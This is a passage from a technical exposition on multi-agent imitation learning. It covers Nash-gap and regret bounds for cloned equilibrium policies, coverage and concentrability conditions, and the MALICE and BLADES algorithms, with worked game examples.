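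Suppose there are three actions and action 3 is the safe one. The table gives player 1's reward per step after s₁, as defined in the proof. Player 2's reward is the negative of player 1's.

| | Player 2 plays 1 | Player 2 plays 2 | Player 2 plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Player 1 plays 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Player 1 plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In s₁, both experts would play 3. Neither expert can gain by changing its opening move, because the other's safe action would hold it to 0. The experts are therefore in a Nash equilibrium.

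A learner copies the opening perfectly but has both players choose action 1 in s₁. Player 2 can change the opening to enter s₁, then play action 1 or 2 while player 1 plays action 1. This earns player 2 one point per step from the third step onwards, for a discounted total of γ²/(1−γ), or about 98 when γ = 0.99. Player 1 loses the same amount. Player 1 could do the same to player 2 by entering s₁ and playing action 2. Anyone who uses the imitated policy against an opponent therefore risks a heavy loss, even though the policy matches the experts exactly when both sides follow it.

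According to Freihaut and colleagues, the learner in Tang and colleagues' game would have a Nash gap of zero if it knew the transitions. It could then compute that recommending action 3 to both agents in s₁ returns them to s₄ even if one of them disobeys. The demonstrations cover s₄, so the learner can follow them from there.

In the zero-sum game, the nine pairs of actions in s₁ lead to nine different states, and the experts visit none of them. Even a learner that knows which pair leads to which state doesn't know which states are bad for which player. For any method that learns only from logged demonstrations, some game of this kind leaves a Nash gap of order 1/(1−γ), even with unlimited demonstrations and full knowledge of the transitions (Theorem 3.2).

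Freihaut and colleagues also ran behaviour cloning on a simplified version of the game, with γ = 0.9 and 1,000 random seeds. Cloning failed when the experts never entered s₁, but it worked when they mixed their usual opening with another equilibrium that passes through s₁, because the log then contained their choices in s₁.

### Two experts who leave the same log

The probability that an expert produces a particular log is the product, over all recorded steps, of the probability of the expert's action in that state and the probability of the next state. If the expert never enters s₁, its policy there does not appear in the product. Two experts who differ only in s₁ therefore produce every possible log with the same probability, so no learning method can distinguish them using only the log.

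Consider three versions of the zero-sum game, in which the safe action in s₁ is 1, 2 or 3. The experts use the same opening in all three and would play the safe action in s₁, so the logs are identical. Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the probabilities with which the learner has player 1 choose each action in s₁. In every version, player 2 has an action that beats both of player 1's unsafe actions. When action k is safe, player 2 can therefore gain

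98 · (1 − m_k)

The three probabilities add up to one, so this gain averages 98 × 2/3, or about 65, over the three versions. At least one version must reach that average, so no learner can keep player 2's gain below 65 in all three. A learner that chooses the three actions equally often keeps it to about 65. With ten actions, the best a learner can do is about 88.

More demonstrations don't help, because they revisit the same states and never reach s₁. Cloning needs some rule for unvisited states, and choosing actions uniformly at random is not a safe default. Under that default, the second agent in Tang and colleagues' game would play action 1 in s₁ a third of the time, and the first agent could gain at least 8/3 by playing action 2 in both states.

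A better optimiser doesn't help either, because the training loss covers only the recorded states and the learner with a regret of 8 already has the lowest possible loss. A neural network's recommendation in s₁ depends on its initial weights and on how closely s₁ resembles states in the log. That recommendation may match the expert's, but the loss is the same if it doesn't.

With a simulator, the learner can enter s₁ and see where each action leads, but the simulator contains neither the expert's recommendations nor the agents' rewards. The game against a worst-case reward, which uses a simulator to prevent compounding errors, can't improve the learner here. It relies on finding a reward under which the expert outscores the learner, and no such reward exists when their occupancy measures are identical. Tang and colleagues conclude that interaction with the environment can't by itself control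 the errors that deviations cause. As Freihaut and colleagues point out, knowing the transitions happens to be enough in Tang and colleagues' game, but it is not enough in the zero-sum game.

Someone who also knew the true rewards would not need the expert's advice in s₁, but people usually turn to imitation because they don't know the rewards.

### When an exact match is enough

In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault and colleagues ask when a perfect copy of a Nash equilibrium is itself a Nash equilibrium. The answer depends on whether the copy matches actions as well as states, and on whether the expert visits every state.

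Write μ(s) for the share of time that a policy spends in state s, and ρ(s, a) for its occupancy measure. In any state that the policy visits, its action probabilities follow by division:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / μ(s)

Two policies with the same occupancy measure must therefore agree in every state they visit. If the expert visits every state, the learner's policy is identical to the expert's, so its Nash gap is also zero. Where μ(s) is zero, the formula divides zero by zero, and the learner's policy can be anything.

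Full coverage is a strong requirement, since no traffic log contains every possible arrangement of cars. In a small environment, starting some episodes in each state satisfies it. If an episode starts in s with probability ν₀(s), any policy spends at least a share (1−γ)ν₀(s) of its discounted time there. The result also assumes an exact match. With a finite log, the remaining error depends on how often the expert visits the states that a deviation reaches.

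Matching the distribution of states alone is not enough, even with full coverage, because different actions can lead to the same distribution. For example, a car that drives clockwise around three junctions and one that drives anticlockwise both spend a third of their time at each junction. This matters for methods that learn from recordings of where agents went but not what they did.

Bergerault and colleagues prove the point with a game that has three states, two players with two actions each, and a random starting state. The players share one reward. The experts always play (1, 1) and earn 2/3 per step on average. The learner always plays (1, 2), which produces the same distribution of states but earns −1 per step. Player 2 can restore the experts' behaviour alone by switching to action 1, so the Nash gap is at least

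(2/3 − (−1)) / (1−γ) = (5/3) / (1−γ)

When γ = 0.99, this is about 167. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so returns lie between −100 and 100 and the gap can't exceed 200.

This failure is easier to detect than the one in Tang and colleagues' game. The learner does badly even when everyone obeys, so the value gap is also 167, and someone measuring returns would notice the failure without considering deviations. When the actions match too, the value gap is zero and measuring returns would not reveal the failure.

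Bergerault and colleagues adapt Tang and colleagues' example to discounted games to show that matching the expert's states and actions still fails when the expert never visits some states. The table summarises how large the Nash gap can be after an exact match with an expert that plays a Nash equilibrium.

| What the learner matches | Expert visits every state | Expert misses some states |
|---|---|---|
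| States and actions | 0 | Of order 1/(1−γ) |
| States only | At least (5/3)/(1−γ) in some games | Of order 1/(1−γ) |

### Computing the best response

To find the regret of a learned policy, hold the other agents to that policy and calculate the most that the remaining agent could earn. This is a single-agent problem, because the others' behaviour becomes part of the environment. When the agents act independently, the deviating agent i faces the transition probabilities

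P̄ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where the sum runs over the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ. Averaging rᵢ in the same way gives the agent's expected reward r̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ).

The best return from each state then follows by working backwards from the end of the episode. Set V_{H+1}(s) = 0, and for each earlier step h calculate

V_h(s) = max over aᵢ of [ r̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) + Σ P̄ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) · V_{h+1}(s′) ]

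The average of V₁ over the starting states is the agent's best possible return. Subtracting Jᵢ(π), the return the agent gets by obeying, gives the gain from its best deviation. The Nash gap is the largest such gain across all agents. Freihaut and colleagues use this method in their experiments, solving each single-agent problem by value iteration under the true rewards.

Applied to the first agent in Tang and colleagues' game, with H = 10, the calculation gives these values:

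| State | Best return if the second agent follows the learner | Best return if the second agent follows the expert |
|---|---|---|
| s₃ | 8 | 8 |
| s₄ | 0 | 0 |
| s₁ | 8 | 0 |
| s₂ | 0 | 0 |
| s₀ | 8 | 0 |

The columns first differ in s₁, where the second agent plays 1 under the learner's advice and 3 under the expert's. This difference carries back to s₀. The same calculation for the second agent gives 0 in s₀ under either policy, so the learner's regret is 8 and the expert's is 0.

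Working backwards matters because the profitable deviation requires two changes. If the first agent plays 2 only in s₀, the agents reach s₁ but then move to s₄, and if it plays 2 only in s₁, they never reach s₁. A test that changed one recommendation at a time would therefore find no gain and pass the learner. Testing every combination of changes would be slow, because an agent with three actions in each of 19 states has more than a billion possible rules. The backward calculation evaluates only 57 state-action pairs.

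When a mediator coordinates the agents, the recommendation an agent receives may reveal something about what the others will do. A driver who sees a red light can infer that the other driver has a green one. The test must therefore find the deviating agent's best action for each recommendation separately, using the probabilities of the others' actions given that recommendation. A test that ignores the recommendations covers only deviations that use the same action in a state whatever the recommendation, so it may underestimate the regret.

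The test needs the learned policy, each agent's reward, and either the transition probabilities or a simulator. It doesn't need the expert, because it measures R(σ), not the regret gap.

When a game has too many states to calculate regret exactly, a tester can instead use reinforcement learning to train one agent against the fixed policies of the others. Any improvement this agent finds is a lower bound on the regret, apart from sampling error. If it finds none, either the policy is robust or the training failed to find a profitable deviation. Training could fail this way in Tang and colleagues' game, where an agent that explores by changing one action at a time would receive no reward to guide it towards the profitable combination of actions.

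The path of a successful deviation also indicates what went wrong. If it passes through states missing from the log, as in this game, the likely cause is missing advice. If it stays in states that the log covers well, the learner may have copied the expert badly, or the expert's policy may have had high regret.

### Testing without the true rewards

When the true rewards are unknown, a reward inferred from the same log is a poor substitute. For example, the zero reward fits any log, and every policy passes the test under it. In Tang and colleagues' game, the inferred reward would have to be correct for s₃ and the states after it, which the expert never visits.

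A tester who knows roughly what the agents care about can do better. In the earlier example, a driver's penalty is w₁ · minutes + w₂ · tolls, with both weights between 0 and 1, so the driver's gain from any deviation is a weighted sum of the minutes and euros saved. The regret is the largest such gain over all drivers and deviations. A maximum of weighted sums is convex in the weights, so the regret is highest at a corner of the range, where each weight is 0 or 1.

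For example, suppose a driver has two possible deviations. One saves four minutes and costs two euros more, for a gain of 4w₁ − 2w₂. The other saves one euro and takes three minutes longer, for a gain of w₂ − 3w₁. The driver can also obey and gain 0. The largest gain at each corner is:

| Weight on minutes | Weight on tolls | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

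No driver with weights in this range can gain more than 4, so there is no need to test the weights in between. The number of corners doubles with each extra feature. Ten features would take 1,024 tests per driver, which is feasible if each test is quick.

The result is useful only if the class of rewards is fairly narrow. If the class contains all possible rewards, one of them penalises an agent for doing whatever the planner recommends. Every policy, including the expert's, would have high regret under that reward. With a very wide class, a policy's regret is informative only when compared with the expert's, and that comparison requires the expert's advice in the unvisited states.

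### Estimating exploitability from the imitation error

The test is needed because the imitation error, though easier to measure than the Nash gap, bounds only the value gap. If ε_ρ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures, the value gap is at most ε_ρ/(1−γ). With ε_ρ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, no agent loses more than 1 in value, out of a possible range of 200.

No comparable upper bound on the Nash gap holds in general. In Tang and colleagues' game, the expert's policy and the learner's policy both have zero imitation error, but one has a regret of 0 and the other 8. Imitation error alone can't distinguish them, so any useful bound needs further information about the game or the expert.

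Bergerault and colleagues also consider the best case. Their Theorem 3 concerns the smallest Nash gap that any policy could have at a given distance ε_ρ from a Nash equilibrium of the game:

m(G, ε_ρ) = min NashGap(π), over all equilibria π_E of G and all policies π with ‖ρ_π − ρ_{π_E}‖₁ = ε_ρ

They prove that computing this number is PPAD-hard, even for two-player, one-round games with fully known rewards. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for the hardest of them. The proof shows that if we could compute m efficiently, we could identify which actions an approximate equilibrium uses and then find an equilibrium efficiently. The result extends to Markov games, since they include one-round games.

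This theorem has limited bearing on the test because it concerns the minimum Nash gap over all policies at a given distance from an equilibrium, whereas someone judging a learned policy has one particular policy. If the game is small enough to list its states and its rewards are known, computing that policy's Nash gap takes only one single-agent calculation for each agent. A lower bound is also of limited use for safety, because the policy could be more exploitable than the bound. The theorem does not rule out looser bounds that are easy to compute, and Bergerault and colleagues derive some under additional assumptions, such as that the experts have dominant strategies.

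## Bounding regret from fixed demonstrations

When nobody can ask the expert for more advice, a regret bound depends on the recorded demonstrations. They must show what the expert does in the states a deviating agent would reach, or something else must determine the advice there, such as a similarity between states or a limit on what the agents can gain.

### Visiting every state

Tang and colleagues begin with a strong requirement. Let d_E(s) be the share of its steps that the expert spends in state s. The demonstrations have coverage β if

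d_E(s) ≥ β for every state s

With β = 0.01, the expert spends at least 1% of its time in every state, so an unlimited log would show what the expert does in every state.

Coverage limits how much a deviation can magnify the cloning error. Let ε be the average disagreement between learner and expert over the expert's states. At worst, a deviation keeps the agents for the whole episode in the one state that the learner copied most badly. The expert spends at least a share β of its time there, so the average disagreement over the deviating agents' states is at most ε/β. If the game is also u-recoverable, meaning that one wrong joint action costs any agent at most u, this disagreement costs on the order of u at each of the H steps. The ordinary value gap obeys the same limit, and adding the two as in the three-part split of regret gives Theorem 5.1:

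R(σ) − R(σ_E) ≤ O(εuH/β)

Inverse reinforcement learning does not improve on the regret bound for behavioral cloning. If the learner's shortfall per step is at most ε under every possible reward, its cloning error is at most 2ε, and the same bound follows. The simulator helped with the value gap, but it does not show how the expert would have responded to a deviation, so the factor 1/β remains.

The factor 1/β can be very large. If a state is reachable only by six unusual turns in a row, and the expert takes each of them one time in ten, the state appears in one episode in a million. Tang and colleagues note that 1/β can grow exponentially with the horizon.

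### A game that tests the bound

To show that the bound is tight, Tang and colleagues modify the game in which a learner matched the log perfectly and still had the largest possible regret. The expert now occasionally enters the critical state s₁. The table gives the probability of each recommendation for β = 0.01, ε = 0.0001, H = 20 and u = 20.

| State | Recommended pair | Next state | Expert | Learner |
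|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | (1, 1) | s₂ | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| s₀ | (2, 1) | s₁ | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| s₁ | (2, 1) | s₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| s₁ | (3, 3) | s₄ | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| s₁ | (1, 1) | s₄ | 0 | 0.1 |

Agents that reach s₃ collect 18 points, and all others collect nothing, so obedient agents earn 0.02 × 0.5 × 18 = 0.18 under either policy.

The first agent's best deviation is to play 2 whenever the mediator recommends 1. In s₀ this always leads to s₁. From there, the agents reach s₃ half the time under the expert's advice, so the deviation earns 9 and the expert's regret is 9 − 0.18 = 8.82. Under the learner, the deviation also turns the mistaken pair (1, 1) into (2, 1), which leads to s₃. The agents then reach s₃ 60% of the time and the deviation earns 10.8, so the learner's regret is 10.62 and the regret gap is 1.8.

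The cloning error behind this gap is tiny. The learner's advice differs from the expert's by 0.1 in a state that 2% of episodes visit, for one step out of 20, and 0.1 × 0.02 / 20 = 0.0001. In general the gap is

εH(u − 2)/(2β)

which has the order that Theorem 5.1 allows, since εuH/β is 4 here.

However, this agreement depends on how one counts β. Coverage is the share of all steps, and the expert spends only 2β/H = 0.001 of its steps in s₁ and β/H = 0.0005 in each state from s₃ onwards. The value 0.01 is the chance that an episode visits one of those later states. By the definition, coverage in this game is therefore 0.0005. The gap of 1.8 then equals ε(u − 2)/(2 × 0.0005), which is of order εu/β, with no factor of H. Theorem 5.1 with β = 0.0005 permits a gap of order 80.

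This is because each state in this game can occur at only one step. A deviating agent can therefore spend at most 1/H of an episode in any one state, which also cancels the H in the upper bound. The factor of H matters in games where a deviating agent can stay in the same state.

For example, suppose a driver earns 1 for each step in a side street, but only if a second driver gives way there. The expert sends the first driver into the side street 1% of the time and always tells the second not to give way, so no deviation gains anything. A learner that tells the second driver to give way with probability 0.01 in the side street has a cloning error of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The first driver can then stay in the side street and earn about 0.01 at each of 20 steps, or 0.2 in total. One joint action changes the return by at most 1, so u = 1, and εuH/β is also 0.2. The order given in Theorem 5.1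 is therefore right in general, although the published game does not establish it.

### MALICE

Cloning gives each state the weight it has in the expert's episodes. Tang and colleagues' algorithm MALICE (Multi-agent Aggregation of Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) gives it the weight it would have after a deviation. It adapts ALICE, a single-agent method that Spencer and colleagues published in 2021, and needs a simulator as well as the log. Each round has four steps:

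1. Run the current policy σ̂ in the simulator with every possible deviation φᵢ of every agent, and record how often the agents reach each state.
2. Divide these frequencies by how often the expert visits each state. The results are the weights.
3. Multiply the cloning loss in each state by its weight, average over the expert's states, and keep the deviation for which the average is largest.
4. Use a no-regret algorithm to choose the next policy in light of the losses from all rounds so far.

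After the last round, MALICE returns the policy that does best on held-out data. In symbols, the loss of a policy σ is

max_{i,φᵢ} E_{s∼d_E} [ (d_{σ̂,φᵢ}(s) / d_E(s)) · ℓ(σ_E(s), σ(s)) ]

where ℓ penalises disagreement with the expert. Multiplying by the ratio turns an average over the expert's states into an average over the deviating agents' states, and coverage keeps the ratio finite. If the final policy's loss is at most ε, its regret gap is at most of order εuH.

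This bound has no factor of 1/β because the loss already contains it. In the game above, the deviation visits s₁ in every episode, so it spends 1/20 of its steps there, compared with the expert's 0.001, which gives a weight of 50. The learner with a cloning error of 0.0001 therefore has a MALICE loss of 0.005, and εuH is 2, just above the true gap of 1.8.

Reweighting also can't add information about rare states. Of 1,000 demonstrations in that game, about 20 pass through s₁, and 20 observations give only a rough estimate of the expert's advice, however heavily the loss weights them. If the policy has separate probabilities for every state, MALICE and cloning learn the same policy, because copying the recorded frequencies is best in each state whatever its weight. The weights matter when the policy class is too simple to fit the expert everywhere. A small neural network will make errors in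 some states, and MALICE's weighting shifts those errors away from the states that a deviating agent would exploit.

Tang and colleagues prove that the order εuH can't be improved, using an example in which a single agent chooses between two paths at the first step. The learner's probability of picking the worse path is εH higher than the expert's, and each time it picks that path it loses u − 1. With the numbers used above, the regret is 0.002 × 19 = 0.038, compared with a bound of 0.04.

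MALICE is impractical as written because it loops over all deviations. An agent with three actions has 3³ = 27 ways of responding to its recommendations in each state, so a game with ten states has 27¹⁰, or about 200 trillion, possible deviations for that agent. Freihaut and colleagues criticise this running time, which is exponential in the number of states. Some of it looks avoidable, because with the policy σ̂ held fixed, finding the deviation that spends the most time in badly copied states is a single-agent planning problem. In a small game, the backward calculation used earlier for best responses solves it. Tang and colleagues leave practical versions to future work.

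### How many demonstrations cloning needs

The bounds so far take the error ε as given. Freihaut and colleagues analyse how much data cloning needs in two-player zero-sum games with discount factor γ, where both experts play a Nash equilibrium. They also drop the requirement that the experts visit every state.

As noted earlier, bounding exploitability means averaging the imitation error over the states that a best response reaches. For player 1, these are the states that arise when it plays its best response to the learned player 2 against the expert player 2. The log does not show those states at the right frequency, so the proof compares frequencies state by state:

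(how often the best response leads to s) / (how often the log shows s)

If a junction makes up 1% of the log and a best response spends 20% of its time there, the ratio for that junction is 20. The largest such ratio limits how much the error can grow. The concentrability coefficient C is the sum of this largest ratio and the corresponding ratio for player 2's best response.

Each ratio is at most 1/β, because the fraction of time a player spends in any state is at most 1, but it can be far smaller. For example, a remote village that the experts almost never visit makes β tiny but doesn't affect C unless a best response leads there. If a best response enters a state that is missing from the log, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

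With N demonstrated episodes, S states and at most A actions per player, Theorem 3.1 states that with probability at least 1 − δ

NashGap ≤ C · 8/(1−γ)² · √( S·A·log²(2S/δ) / N )

Solving for N shows how many episodes guarantee a gap of at most g:

N = 64 · C² · S·A·log²(2S/δ) / ((1−γ)⁴ g²)

C appears squared because it multiplies an error that shrinks as 1/√N. The paper's summary table gives C without the square, which does not follow from the theorem. The table below uses 10 states, 3 actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and g = 1, in a game where returns range from −10 to 10.

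| C | Episodes that guarantee a gap of 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 (the minimum) | 2.8 billion |
| 20 | 280 billion |
| 200 | 28 trillion |

The absolute numbers are pessimistic because the constant and the powers of 1/(1−γ) come from worst-case steps in the proof. How they grow is more informative. If the critical junction appears a tenth as often in the log, the guarantee requires a hundred times as many episodes.

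The formula is also hard to use for planning because C depends on the best responses to the learned policy, which are unknown before training and can't be computed without the true rewards. Bergerault and colleagues object that the coefficient is intractable in general games.

### Deviations that would fail against the expert

Let C_E be the coefficient calculated from best responses to the experts, and C_max the largest coefficient over all policies a learner might end up with. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small C_E is not enough, so the log must also cover some deviations that would lose against the expert.

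The game has three states. In s₁, player 2 alone decides whether to go to s₂, where both players earn 0, or to s₃, where they play a small zero-sum game that slightly favours player 1. An expert player 2 always goes to s₂, so s₃ never appears in a log of the experts' play.

Suppose player 2 must transfer 0.001 to player 1 to enter s₃. In s₃, player 1 has a safe action that loses nothing and another that loses 1 to player 2. The safe action is action 1 in one version of the game and action 2 in another. The experts' logs are identical in both versions, so, as in the earlier game with a safe action, no learner can do well in both. In at least one version, player 2 gains at least 0.499 (0.5 minus the transfer), even if the learner has unlimited data.

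Here C_E has its smallest possible value. The only best response to the expert player 1 is to go to s₂, as the log shows. Entering s₃ would lose 0.001 against the expert, so Freihaut and colleagues call that deviation irrational. The same move is profitable against a learner that does not know the safe action. C_max is infinite because it includes this deviation, which C_E leaves out. The paper's Corollary 3.1 states that every method restricted to a log has a Nash gap of at least (H − 1)/60 in some game of this kind.

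This result corrects an expectation in the earlier paper, where Freihaut and colleagues wrote that C approaches C_E as the amount of data grows, and that cloning should work well when each expert's policy is the only best response to the other's. That reasoning requires the learned policy to approach the expert's in every state an opponent might reach, which never happens in s₃.

The same structure yields a lower bound on the amount of data. Suppose now that the log draws its states from some fixed distribution, so that s₃ appears in a share 1/C_max of the records, each labelled with the experts' actions. Then any method needs a number of records of at least the order of

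C_max / g²

to reach a Nash gap of g. To see where this comes from, let player 1's payoffs in s₃ be as follows, with the toll still in place.

| | Player 2 plays 1 | Player 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays 1 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Player 1 plays 2 | −0.55 | 0.55 |

As player 1, the expert chooses action 1 with probability 0.55 and breaks even whatever player 2 does. In a second version of the game, 0.45 and 0.55 swap places and the expert chooses action 1 with probability 0.45. A learner that can't tell the versions apart does best to choose both actions equally often, and then loses about 0.05 in either version. To do better, it has to find out which probability the expert uses. That takes about 270 observations of s₃ for 95% confidence, or 27,000 records if s₃ makes up 1% of the log. If the two versions were half as far apart, the loss would halve and the number of records needed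 would quadruple.

The proof in the paper instead uses matching pennies with a small bonus for player 1. With those payoffs, player 1 can avoid losing on average by choosing both actions equally often, which would give player 2 no reason to enter s₃. The payoffs above remove this safe strategy, and the same argument then gives the order C_max/g².

The number of demonstrations that suffices for cloning grows as C_max²/g², times powers of the horizon and the sizes of the game. Cloning is "rate-optimal" in g because no method that learns only from a log can improve on the factor 1/g². The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of C_max, so it is not known whether a tenfold increase in C_max requires ten times as much data or a hundred times.

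Freihaut and colleagues also observed the problem in a game that was not designed to produce it. Two agents race across a 3 × 3 grid to a corner, and the first to arrive wins a point from the other. The agents' positions together give 72 states. The researchers computed a Nash equilibrium, cloned it from increasingly large logs, and found that the Nash gap stayed constant. When the experts mixed several equilibria, the logs covered more states and the gap was smaller, but more data still did not reduce it. They could not relate these results to C_max directly, because C_max is difficult to calculate even in a game this small.

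### Features that carry over to unseen states

These lower bounds assume that advice in one state reveals nothing about any other, but a driver who has learned to handle fifty junctions usually has some idea how to handle the next. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* describes each state-action pair by d known features, φ(s, a), such as queue length or the number of lanes, and makes two assumptions about these features.

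The first assumption is that, when the other player follows the expert's policy, a player's expected reward and the probabilities of the next state are weighted sums of the features. The second is that the expert's policy is a limit of policies that choose each action with probability proportional to e^{η w·φ(s,a)}, for some weights w. A learner that estimates the weights from states in the log can then also use them to recommend actions in states outside it. Two experts who differ only in an unseen state may still produce the same log, but the assumptions can rule one of them out.

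Concentrability then compares features instead of states. At each step of the episode, let v be the average feature vector that a deviation produces, and let Λ be the average of φφᵀ over the log. The coefficient C_φ is the largest value of

√( vᵀ Λ⁻¹ v )

over the steps and over the best responses that the learner might face. It is small when v points in a direction that the log covers well. The examples below use two features.

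| Feature vectors in the log | Feature vector after the deviation | √(vᵀΛ⁻¹v) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1), half each | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| (1, 0) in 99%, (0, 1) in 1% | (0, 1) | 10 |
| (1, 0) only | (0, 1) | Infinite |

In the first row, the deviation leads to a state that is not in the log, but its features mix the features of logged states, so the coefficient is as small as it would be for a typical logged state.

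Under these assumptions, cloning reaches a Nash gap of g with a number of demonstrations of order

H⁵ · C_φ² · d / g²

ignoring logarithms and a bound on the size of the game's unknown parameters. The number of states does not appear. If each combination of state and action has its own feature, nothing carries over from one state to another, and the earlier impossibility results apply again.

Useful features have to distinguish whatever matters for rewards and transitions and ignore everything else, and nothing in the log guarantees that a given set does so. Giving every state and action the same description would reduce C_φ to its minimum of 1, but the first assumption would then mean that the next state does not depend on the current state or on anybody's action.

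In the same racing game, the Nash gap depended heavily on the choice of features. Cloning with a separate feature for each of the 288 state-action combinations fitted the training data perfectly but left a large Nash gap. So did cloning with 80 features based on similarities between states. With 262 features from a linear neural network, the gap fell to zero. The improvement evidently did not come from having fewer features. The paper infers from cloning's success that C_φ is small for the network's features, but estimating the coefficient in advance is still an open problem.

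Deep networks do not generalise correctly by default. In Connect Four, the first player can force a win, but a network cloned from a perfect solver won none of its games as first player against an approximate best response. Against five versions of the solver with added noise, it won between 0% and 54% of its games.

### Experts whose best response hardly changes

Another way to need less coverage is to restrict what deviating agents can gain. As noted earlier, if each expert has a dominant strategy, the most profitable deviation from the learned policy is to go back to the expert's own. Bergerault and colleagues show that cloning then has a Nash gap of order

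n·ε_BC/(1−γ)²

for n agents. Here ε_BC is the cloning error of the worst-copied agent, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between its learned and expert action probabilities, averaged over the expert's states.

No coverage condition appears, and the reason is visible in the derivation. Write π for the learned policies, π_E for the experts', and π₋ᵢ for the learned policies of everyone except agent i. The agent's largest gain is

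Jᵢ(π_Eᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(π) = [ Jᵢ(π_Eᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(π_E) ] + [ Jᵢ(π_E) − Jᵢ(π) ]

Both brackets compare some policy with the full set of experts, so we can use the performance difference lemma to average the disagreement over the experts' states, which are the states in the log. In the first bracket n − 1 agents differ from the experts, and in the second all n do, so the total is at most (2n − 1)·ε_BC/(1−γ)². With two agents, γ = 0.9 and ε_BC = 0.001, no agent can gain more than 0.3, in a game where returns range from −10 to 10.

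Dominant strategies are rare, so Bergerault and colleagues generalise the result with a property they call best-response continuity. The idea is that a small change in the other agents' policies should change an agent's best response only a little. A simple version shows how this helps. Suppose that when the others' policies are off by ε_BC, agent i's best response differs from the expert's policy by at most L·ε_BC, averaged over the states that arise when agent i plays the expert's policy against the learned ones. Replacing the expert's policy with the true best response then adds at most L·ε_BC/(1−γ)² to the gain, and the bound becomes

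(L + 2n − 1)·ε_BC/(1−γ)²

A dominant strategy corresponds to L = 0.

The three-state game has no finite L, because player 2's best response switches completely from s₂ to s₃ even though the learner's error on the experts' states is zero. Bergerault and colleagues argue that standard regularisation encourages continuity, and the toll example shows why. In the version with a loss of about 0.05, entering s₃ is worth −0.001 to player 2 against the expert and 0.049 against the learner. If player 2 cares only about payoff, it never enters against the expert and always enters against the learner. If it also receives a bonus for randomness and chooses each option with probability proportional to e^{value/0.1}, it enters 50% of the time against the expert and 62% against the learner.

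A regularised expert also solves much of the coverage problem, since half of its logged episodes would now pass through s₃. But the smooth response describes a player who values randomness. An opponent who wants only to win can still switch abruptly, and a bound based on regularised best responses does not limit that opponent's gain.

### Large populations

In a city with a million drivers, one driver's detour barely affects the traffic. A mean-field game models the limit of infinitely many agents, where a single agent has no effect on the population. It tracks the share of the population in each state instead of the individual agents, and each agent's rewards and transitions depend on those shares and on its own state and action. According to Freihaut and colleagues, Ramponi and colleagues were the first to study imitation through the Nash gap in this setting, in 2023.

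In the large-population limit, one driver's deviation does not change how the rest of the population moves, so it is unnecessary to know how the expert would have redirected the others, as it is in small games. The payoff from deviating depends only on the rewards, the transitions and how the population moves over time. If a learner reproduces the expert's population exactly, every agent therefore has the same payoffs from deviating as under the expert, including in states that nobody visits.

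A learner that copies with small errors can still fail, because the errors can feed on themselves. Let D_h be the difference between the learner's and the expert's populations at step h, as a sum of absolute differences between shares. Let ε be the cloning error at each step, measured in the same way and averaged over the expert's population. Finally, let κ measure how strongly an agent's transition probabilities react to the population. Then

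D_{h+1} ≤ (1 + κ)·D_h + ε

The existing difference carries over to the next step, κ·D_h is the extra movement it causes, and ε is the new error. If the populations start out equal, after h steps the difference is at most

ε · ((1 + κ)^h − 1)/κ

or εh if κ = 0. With ε = 0.0001 and 20 steps, the limits are:

| κ | Largest possible difference after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 |
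| 1 | 2 (no overlap at all) |

When crowding affects only rewards, κ is zero and errors add up as they do for a single agent. The bound grows exponentially with the horizon when crowding also affects where agents end up.

Such growth can occur. Suppose drivers on a main road earn 1 per step, and drivers in the side streets earn nothing and stay there. The expert tells everyone to go with the flow of traffic. A driver who does so ends up in the side streets with a probability equal to the share of drivers already there. Under the expert that share is zero, so everyone stays on the main road and earns 20 over 20 steps. A driver could instead hold the lane, but would earn no more by doing so.

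If a learner misdirects one driver in 10,000 at the first step and copies the expert perfectly afterwards, the share of drivers in the side streets roughly doubles at each step and is more than half by step 14. Drivers who follow the learner's directions earn about 13 on average, while a driver who stays in the lane still earns 20. The learner's regret is therefore about 7, compared with zero for the expert.

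The value gap is also about 7. This is consistent with the quadratic bound for cloning, which uses the error in the joint recommendation. When a planner misdirects each of a million drivers with probability 0.0001, that error is close to 1, so the bound is uninformative here. In a large population that reacts to itself, a tiny error per driver therefore guarantees neither a small value gap nor low regret unless the horizon is short or κ is small.

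## Bounding regret by asking the expert

A learner that can query the expert chooses which states to ask about, so it can get advice that the log lacks. In the game where a perfect copy of the log had the largest possible regret, one answer about s₁ would have prevented that regret.

Expert queries matter more in multi-agent imitation than in single-agent imitation. Foster and colleagues proved that with one agent, queries do not improve on behavior cloning in general, while a simulator can prevent compounding errors. Freihaut and colleagues point out that the situation reverses with several agents. A learner that fully knows the transitions can still have a large Nash gap, whereas one that queries the expert can achieve a small gap without any coverage condition.

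### Simulating every deviation

Tang and colleagues' algorithm BLADES (Bend Learner, Aggregate Datasets of Expert Suggestions) extends DAgger to agents who may deviate. It starts from a cloned policy and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy σ̂ in a simulator with every possible deviation φᵢ of every agent.
2. Ask the expert what it would recommend in the states that these runs reach.
3. For each deviation, average the learner's disagreement with the expert over those states, and take the largest average as the loss.
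4. Choose the next policy with a no-regret algorithm, as MALICE does.

The loss of a policy σ is

max_{i,φᵢ} E_{s∼d_{σ̂,φᵢ}} [ ℓ(σ_E(s), σ(s)) ]

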